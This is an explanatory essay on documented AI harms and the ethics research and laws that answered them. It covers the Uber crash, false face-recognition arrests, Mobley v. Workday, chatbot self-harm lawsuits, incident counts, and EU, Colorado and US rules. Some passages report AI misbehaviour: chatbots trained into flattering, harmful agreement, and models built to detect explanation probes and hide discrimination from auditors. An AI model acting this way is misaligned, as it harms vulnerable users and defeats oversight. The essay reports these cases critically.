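In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's records.

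| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the label to "other", an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Changed it back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and delayed any emergency response |
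| 0.2 | Ended the delay, began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It used an object's recent positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's label changed. Because Herzberg's label kept changing, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily across the road.

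Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency manoeuvres so that it would not brake suddenly for false alarms. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. Hard braking can stop a car from that speed in about 30 metres, so the car could have avoided the crash if the software had braked earlier.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment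 in 2023 and received three years' probation.

According to the NTSB, Herzberg's choice to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash. With so many causes, it would not make sense to assign the software an exact percentage of the blame. But the records show that the software failed at a basic task, and that Uber relied on a bored human to catch such failures.

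The 2018 crash involved one company's unfinished software and is a poor guide to driverless cars today. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

This is Waymo's own analysis, and it depends on how well the company matched human drivers to the places where its cars operate. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because American drivers are involved in somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would be expected to have about three fatal crashes, too few for a firm comparison. Injury crashes are common enough to give a much more reliable result.

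A driverless car can crash much less often than human drivers do and still behave dangerously in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued operating on city streets, according to the same Fortune report.

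### Arrests after false face-recognition matches

A face-recognition search finds people who look like a suspect but doesn't establish that any of them is the suspect. The harm comes when police treat a resemblance as proof of identity.

Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 after software matched his old driving licence photograph with a blurry image of a shoplifter. Police put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose him but had seen only the video, not the theft itself. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

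The second restriction matters because a line-up may not provide independent evidence, even though it seems to. The software has already searched a huge collection for the face most like the suspect's. If the person it found is innocent, a witness who compares the line-up with a memory or a video will probably still choose him because he looks like the suspect, and police will then have what appear to be two pieces of evidence based on one resemblance.

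In January 2025 a Washington Post investigation counted at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. The newspaper found that officers had often skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi or comparing the suspect's height or build. More cases have been reported since. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident in Manhattan, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described and his phone's location data put him miles away.

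These cases prove that false matches have led to arrests, but eight is a minimum, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software, and an innocent person may accept a plea bargain without ever finding out. Dividing eight by the number of searches would therefore not give an error rate. Laboratory tests have found that many algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces, which may have contributed to the pattern. The make-up of police photo databases and the way officers choose whom to investigate may also have contributed. In nearly every known case, police could have prevented the harm with an ordinary check before the arrest.

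### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had a chance to consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection allegedly arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

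American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday didn't employ Mobley. His lawyers argue that the law also covers an employer's agents, and that an employer makes Workday its agent by letting Workday's software reject applicants, which hands over part of the hiring decision. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on this basis, but rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she also let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join.

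The theory matters because a shared system can repeat the same mistake across many employers. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same score in the same way, it is 1 in 5. Applying to the other four would not help her, and suing one employer would not fix the problem at the others. But employers can set up Workday's tools differently, so the risk probably falls between these two figures.

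On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even to out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

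None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminates, because at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. Proving those facts will require evidence about what the software computed and what each employer did with the result.

Workday says the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. It also says the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But other information can indicate a protected trait even when the software isn't given that trait. For example, a two-year gap in a CV may be the result of cancer treatment. It has not been proved that Workday's software rejects people for such gaps.

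There has been little other litigation of this kind, perhaps partly because suing over new technology is complicated, as Claims Journal notes.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his main confidant over several months, discussed suicide with him in detail and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides. An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot from Character.AI.

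The plaintiffs mostly argue that the companies designed a dangerous product. In the OpenAI cases, they argue in part that training made the chatbot too eager to please. Training on users' ratings can reward the wrong answer, because a distressed person may prefer an answer that agrees with everything she says to one that urges her to call someone.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer rates each answer by multiplying the user's expected approval by a weight, then adding a score for safety and quality. An answer that encourages the user to get help scores 0.8 for safety and quality and 0.4 for approval. An answer that agrees that things are hopeless scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the weight is 0.2, the helpful answer has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.68. If the weight is 1, the harmful answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2, and training makes similar answers more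 likely.

OpenAI has acknowledged a problem of this type in a different context. In late April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. This shows that the alleged mechanism is real, but OpenAI released the update two weeks after Raine died, so it can't have caused his death. His parents would need evidence about the earlier versions he used.

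OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it argued that Raine had thought about suicide before he started using ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. In August 2025 it had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it later introduced parental controls. Character.AI disputed the claims against it but barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families.

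When a case settles, no court decides whether the chatbot caused the death. Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave dangerous answers, and they are much more evidence than investigators usually have after a suicide. It is harder to work out what would have happened without those answers. Teenagers who talk to a chatbot about suicide are often already at high risk, and some may get help because the chatbot suggests it. A company can still be at fault for answers that no responsible person would give, even if nobody can prove that better ones would have saved the user's life.

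### Counting incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI in public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI reports that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure. The monitor's six-month average was 326 incidents a month, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

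The gap is mostly due to how each one collects incidents. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check whether AI was involved enough to include it. This makes the records more reliable, but it is slow and favours prominent cases and those reported in English-language media. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories in many languages. It covers much more, but people check each case less.

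Both collections define harm broadly. The AI Incident Database includes cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Stanford HAI gives three examples from 2025. The chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler after an update loosened its restrictions, fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from fans, and criminals built websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. The totals include both deliberate fraud, as in the last two examples, and unintended harm.

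The totals also give every incident the same weight, so a year with ten small incidents would look worse than a year with one disaster. A wrongful arrest can count as much as a benefits scandal that harms tens of thousands of families.

Neither total is a rate of harm, because neither accounts for how much people used AI. If use tripled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would fall by almost half. The number of recorded incidents can also rise without any increase in harm. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed in each of two years, and journalists report 10% of the cases in the first year and 15% in the second. The database would show an increase from 100 to 150. Journalists have become much more interested in AI, which probably explains some of the recent rise, but nobody knows how much.

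Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database probably misses many incidents because it relies on public media reports. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since reporters cover fatal car crashes, but a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. Totals for past years also change as editors add older cases. There is no agreed standard for which incidents count as serious.

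Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Unlike the databases, their survey also counts organisations without incidents. But companies may not notice, or want to report, harm to people outside them, and the survey didn't cover China.

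A useful rate of harm requires the number of harmful events, the amount of use and a fair comparison with what would happen without the system. Waymo can provide all three for injury crashes because it records every mile its cars drive and can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. For a hiring tool, researchers would need the number of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects out of all those it assesses, and the number that recruiters would wrongly reject without it. Employers would have to keep records of rejected applicants and find out how some of them performed elsewhere, since newspaper reports can't provide this information.

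## How findings of harm shaped AI ethics research and rules

Evidence that an algorithm has hurt people doesn't by itself show that researchers should respond. People could instead sue, change the law or stop using the system. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, justify the field by pointing to discriminatory policing, medical care and advertising, and other writers have reasoned in much the same way. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

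1. Algorithms in use harm people.
2. Many of these harms follow from choices that people made when designing the systems.
3. The harms fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
4. Research that aims only at greater accuracy will not remove them.

If all four are true, somebody needs to study those choices and their effects directly.

### Testing the argument

Few people now deny that systems such as Robodebt hurt people. Human decision-makers might have hurt more, but the argument for AI ethics research and rules requires only that someone could have avoided the harm. Judges in the bail study jailed defendants less accurately than a model could have, and automated underwriting of loans was less racially disparate than manual underwriting. The hospital algorithm may also have been better than doctors choosing unaided, yet it missed sick Black patients whom it would have identified with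 a different target. The comparison with humans matters more for deciding how much effort the problem deserves. That depends on how often harm occurs, which nobody knows for most systems.

Design choices such as the hospital algorithm's cost target and the one-second delay in Uber's test car clearly caused some of the harm. But in the Dutch benefits affair, the repayment rules caused much of the harm, and a researcher who studied only the model would have missed them. The COMPAS proofs also showed that designers can't avoid some gaps in error rates, although someone still chooses which rates to equalise. The premise holds up best if "design" includes the rules and institutions around a model, but then computer scientists can't do all of the research.

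The claim about unequal harm is true of many documented harms but not all. Epic's sepsis model missed most sepsis cases across a whole hospital, and tests of chatbots on CVs have had conflicting results about which race the chatbots favour. The sepsis model still deserved investigation, so the case for studying harm doesn't depend on inequality, although the case for concentrating on fairness does.

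Better products have reduced some harms. Microsoft nearly closed the accuracy gap in its software for guessing gender from faces, but only after outsiders had tested darker-skinned women separately in *Gender Shades*. Even with perfect predictions, a hospital that selects patients by predicted cost will still choose the wrong ones, because cost is not the same as medical need.

Another assumption in the argument is that research reduces harm. Birhane and colleagues doubt this for risk scores used in court. They argue that work on making the scores fairer helps maintain a punitive system and crowds out questions such as how to help people return to society after prison. A defendant about to be scored would still benefit from a more accurate score. The two kinds of work are compatible but compete for researchers' time.

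### Research before the famous cases

Researchers had worked on many of these questions long before ProPublica wrote about COMPAS. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists began asking what made an exam unfair to a minority. In 1968 Anne Cleary proposed calling a college entrance test biased if it consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group. Flores and colleagues applied much the same standard to COMPAS almost fifty years later.

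As early as 1988, the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against applicants by using a computer program to screen them. A member of staff had written the program to reproduce past selectors' decisions, and it marked down women and people with non-European names.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined 17 systems and classified bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designer's own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, if a travel agent's screen has room for only a few flights, the order of the list largely determines which airline gets the booking. Emergent bias appears after release, when a system's users or their circumstances change. Suresh and Guttag's later list of seven sources of harm is more detailed,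 but much of it fits into these three groups.

Computer scientists began to study discrimination by learned models in about 2008. In 2011 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, which they expressed as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two borrowers are 0.05 apart, a lender is not allowed to give one a 90% chance of approval and the other 80%. Choosing d is the hard part, because a lender that counts couriers as very different from office workers can treat them almost as differently as it likes. Dwork and colleagues had real practices in mind, and cited a Wall Street Journal report on websites that used tracking data to decide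 which credit cards to show a visitor.

### Workshops, campaigns and conferences

In 2014 Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a leading machine-learning conference. Face-detection software had failed to find Joy Buolamwini's face until she put on a white mask, and in 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The AI ethics conferences AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, originally called FAT*) both began in 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades* at the first FAT* meeting.

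COMPAS and *Gender Shades* changed what the field worked on, though they can't have created it. Chouldechova wrote her proof, and Kleinberg and colleagues theirs, within months of ProPublica's article, and both addressed the dispute. Birhane and colleagues also found that ProPublica's study was among the works most cited by papers at the two conferences.

Growth in the number of papers is weaker evidence of influence. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a large increase in research since 2016, but also a surge of investment and interest in AI since 2012, so more people would probably have written about AI ethics even without a scandal.

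Many of the field's researchers worked for the companies whose products they studied, and a dispute at Google raised doubts about their independence. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from huge, poorly documented collections of web text. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for agreeing and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

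Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. FAccT then suspended Google's sponsorship. The paper appeared at FAccT that March.

Both sides agree that managers did not want the paper published under Google's name as it stood, but they disagree about whether Gebru resigned and whether the paper was good enough. Outsiders can't tell how many other papers from company laboratories have met the same objection, because a paper withdrawn before publication leaves no public trace.

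### Six concerns about algorithms

Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the field's concerns into six types in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016). They started from the idea that an algorithm turns data into evidence, which a person or the software itself then acts on. Three types of concern are about the evidence, two are about the effects of the action, and one is about working out who is responsible. The table applies them to Dana, the hypothetical courier whose lender gave her a risk score of 0.23 and refused her a loan.

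| Concern | What can go wrong | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | A correlation may not justify acting on one person | About 23 in 100 similar borrowers defaulted, but Dana might well repay |
| Inscrutable evidence | People can't follow how the data led to the result | Dana can't find out what raised her score |
| Misguided evidence | The result is only as reliable as the data | One branch recorded late payments that another ignored |
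| Unfair outcomes | A decision can be unfair even if the evidence is sound | Couriers as a group find it hard to borrow |
| Transformative effects | Algorithms change how people behave and see the world | People avoid courier work to protect their scores |
| Traceability | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and who should answer for it | The lender blames its software supplier, which blames the lender's records |

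Tsamados and colleagues updated the map in 2021. They found 4,891 papers published between November 2016 and March 2020, and reviewed 118 of them along with 37 other works. They kept the six concerns and added what researchers had learned about each. For example, they argue that having enough data doesn't make evidence conclusive, because more data can also produce more false patterns. A lender that tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level will find about 50 that seem to predict default.

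They also treat transparency only as a means to other goals. If a lender published its scoring formula, Dana could check it for mistakes, but other applicants could use it to manipulate their scores. Applicants with the best digital skills would gain most, creating a new inequality.

The map helps an organisation check what it may have overlooked. It doesn't rank the concerns or show how often each leads to harm.

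### Research that answered particular harms

The clearest sign of influence is research that tried to solve a problem the documented cases had exposed. Findings of unequal error rates led to many papers on how to measure fairness. In October 2016, five months after ProPublica's article, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed that a model should have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. They showed how to achieve this with a finished model by setting separate thresholds and, where necessary, making some decisions at random. Their main example was credit scores, and Hardt had worked on fairness for years, so ProPublica's article doesn't fully explain their proposal. The method also faces a legal obstacle in American hiring, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes.

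Opaque decisions led researchers to study how to explain them. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. For Dana, a program would search for the features x′ closest to her own x that bring the risk score r(x′) below the lender's threshold of 0.20. If every £500 of debt adds 0.01 to her score, paying off £1,600 would lower it from 0.23 to 0.198, so the lender could tell her that it would have approved her with £1,600 less debt. This gives her useful advice while letting the lender keep its model secret. But other changes might also have worked, and the lender can choose which one to mention.

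Explanations can also mislead. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they scored realistic cases. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, feed a model many slightly altered inputs and measure how its output changes. These inputs often looked unlike any real person, so the models could detect them and switch to harmless rules. The explanations then showed no sign that the models used race. An auditor who relies only on such explanations could clear a discriminatory system.

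Poorly documented data led Gebru and colleagues to propose datasheets for datasets in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet that lists test results and recommended uses. A dataset's sheet records why someone collected the data, whom it covers, whether those people consented and which uses to avoid. A year later Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, which report a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups and combinations of groups. Gebru also worked on *Gender Shades*, which makes the link between findings of harm and these proposals unusually direct.

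When Tsamados and colleagues wrote their review, public documentation was still uncommon and had no agreed format. Leading developers now publish long reports on their models, but Stanford HAI found that these reports seldom include results on the standard fairness tests.

Researchers worked on auditing because nobody was clearly responsible for the harms. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues had already suggested testing online platforms the way campaigners test landlords for discrimination, by sending matched pairs of applicants. In 2020 Raji, Smart and colleagues described how a company could audit its own system before release. The auditors would record the system's intended use, the people it might affect, the test results and the final decision, so that someone could later trace who had accepted which risk. Internal auditors can see much more than outsiders, but the company decides whether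 anybody else reads their findings.

### How many ethics papers deal with harm

Birhane and colleagues examined AI ethics research itself, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing use of technology or with specific people, and abstract if it relied on hypothetical cases or treated fairness mainly as mathematics. They also judged how seriously each paper addressed unequal effects on different groups. They found that 52% of the papers were concrete, but 71% either didn't mention unequal effects or mentioned them only in passing.

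| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 41% | 59% |
| No mention of unequal effects | 61% | 29% |
| Substantial or central treatment of unequal effects | 12% | 37% |

The improvement came from AIES, where the share of papers that ignored unequal effects fell from 70% to 34%. At FAccT that share rose from 12% to 22%, but the 12% is unreliable because its first conference had only about 16 papers. The combined figures also improved because FAccT, whose papers were less likely to ignore unequal effects, published a growing proportion of the total.

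Pairs of readers usually agreed on how to classify a paper, but some categories depend on the surveyors' own values. They judged one paper inadequate because it proposed using predicted rearrests to direct people to social services without, in their view, examining racism in the justice system. Another researcher might consider that project a direct response to harm. An abstract paper can respond to a real case, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem did. The survey therefore shows how rarely researchers discussed the people affected, which differs somewhat from how rarely their work could help those people.

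Birhane and colleagues found that many papers using ProPublica's data treated it as a convenient dataset for testing a new fairness method and ignored how the police had produced the arrest records. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites another four-year study of FAccT, which found that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance.

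In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues explained why such work can go wrong. Computer scientists solve problems by abstraction, leaving out whatever seems irrelevant, and in questions of fairness they often leave out what matters most. Selbst and colleagues warned that the resulting methods could be "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided", and described five traps:

- **Framing.** A team checks whether a risk score is fair but not what judges do with it.
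- **Portability.** A company takes a tool designed for one setting and sells it for another, where fairness may require something else.
- **Formalism.** A formula replaces questions that people need to argue about, such as whether a defendant had a proper chance to reply.
- **Ripple effects.** The tool changes the institution that adopts it, for example by making judges care more about predicted risk than about rehabilitation.
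- **Solutionism.** Nobody asks whether the best answer might involve no technology at all.

This criticism can obscure the benefits of abstraction. The COMPAS proofs apply to any imperfect score in any court because they leave out the details of Broward County. They ended a search for a score that would satisfy both sides. But they couldn't show a court which errors matter more, or whether arrests were a fair measure of reoffending.

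### Principles and publicity

Companies and governments responded to the cases with guidelines. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed in how they defined the principles and who should carry them out, so these counts overstate the agreement among them.

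There is little evidence that principles change what engineers do. In 2018 McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Those who had been told to consider a professional code of ethics made much the same decisions as those who hadn't. Mittelstadt later argued that principles work better in medicine because doctors, unlike AI developers, share a duty to their patients, have long experience of turning principles into practice and can lose their licence.

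Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethics as publicity or to avoid regulation. In March 2019 Google announced an outside ethics council, then dissolved it just over a week later because staff objected to one of the members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the EU's expert group on AI, complained that after pressure from industry the group had dropped the "red lines" he wanted around certain uses of AI.

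Elettra Bietti replied in 2020 that critics should not reject moral reasoning just because companies misuse it, since critics need it themselves to explain what is wrong with a product. Some work inside companies has gone against their interests, including the paper that led to Gebru's departure. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon paused police use of its product. Both decisions came after tests had exposed the products' errors, but also during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so they can't be credited to the research alone. One of Metzinger's red lines, a ban on social scoring, later became part of EU law.

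### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, education and policing. Developers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system. These duties resemble proposals from research on datasheets, explanations and audits, but that research may not have inspired them all, because EU product-safety law had long required risk assessments and technical files.

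Companies don't have to meet most of the Act's high-risk requirements yet. The original deadline for systems such as hiring software was 2 August 2026. An amendment extending it came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the extension to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Without agreed standards, a company can't easily prove that it meets a legal requirement. But job applicants whom biased software rejects in the meantime don't have the Act's high-risk protections.

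Other parts of the amendment respond to present harms more directly. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process that information. The AI Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed to check for bias. The amendment extends this exception to organisations that use those systems and to the developers and users of other AI, but only where the data are strictly necessary.

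The amendment also bans AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It extends to general-purpose image generators if such output is foreseeable and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops that duty and the requirement for annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each.

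The law that remains, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when they use such software. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive a plain description of the software's role within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

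These rights would help someone whose file contained a mistake. They are less useful against a biased model, because one applicant's correct file doesn't reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants. Human review may not help much either, because people in the University of Washington experiment closely followed biased recommendations. Existing discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant would have to find evidence that the original law might have required the company to collect.

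It is also unclear when enforcement will begin. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026. A court order suspending enforcement also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The suspension was still in place in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). In November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the date the duties begin.

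The detailed rules are in dispute too. The attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

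### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without a good enough business reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as discrimination in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote it into law in 1991. It is especially relevant to algorithms because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

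In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that gave employers a simple check based on the same impact ratio that New York City's audit rule uses. A ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer should then show that the test measures something the job requires.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aimed to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), it concluded that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent.

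Their main argument is that an employer that fears liability for unequal results may start choosing people by race to even them out. The memorandum gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination. The same worry applies to some technical remedies, such as separate thresholds for each race, but much less to choosing a better training target, which can reduce a disparity without treating any individual differently because of race.

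Under the memorandum's reading of the law, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to show that this specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues could show something like this for the hospital algorithm because they had its inputs and could train new models to predict other outcomes. A rejected job applicant has no such access, and the Office of Legal Counsel would require evidence of causation from the first stage of a lawsuit, before the applicant can normally demand the employer's records.

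The memorandum would probably make claims filed with the commission harder to win, CBS News reported, but it isn't a court ruling. Employers can still lose disparate-impact cases in court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The commission can't stop private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley from suing, and state laws remain in force.

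The commission has since put much of this policy into effect. In December 2026 it approved a final rule withdrawing the 1978 guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The same month it voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Employers with at least 100 staff had submitted these figures every year since 1966. When it proposed the change in July, the commission argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcing the law and that the burden outweighed the benefit, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). Because the figures covered employees and not applicants, investigators could not use them to see whom software had rejected,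 though they could use them to decide which companies to look at. Europe has just moved the other way by letting more organisations use such data to look for bias.

The memorandum has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring software for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A company that finds a disparity and corrects it by race could face a claim of intentional discrimination. If a company stops testing, it creates less evidence for a plaintiff to use, but it can still be sued over any disparity and won't know whether its software is turning away good applicants.

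## The dispute over present harms and future risks

Some researchers document biased software and wrongful arrests, while others fear that far more capable AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Most of the first group work in AI ethics and most of the second in AI safety. They had disagreed for years about which problem deserved priority, and the dispute intensified in spring 2023. That March, an open letter eventually signed by more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how researchers on present harms objected that the March letter focused on speculation and disregarded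 people whom the industry was already hurting.

### The case for putting present harms first

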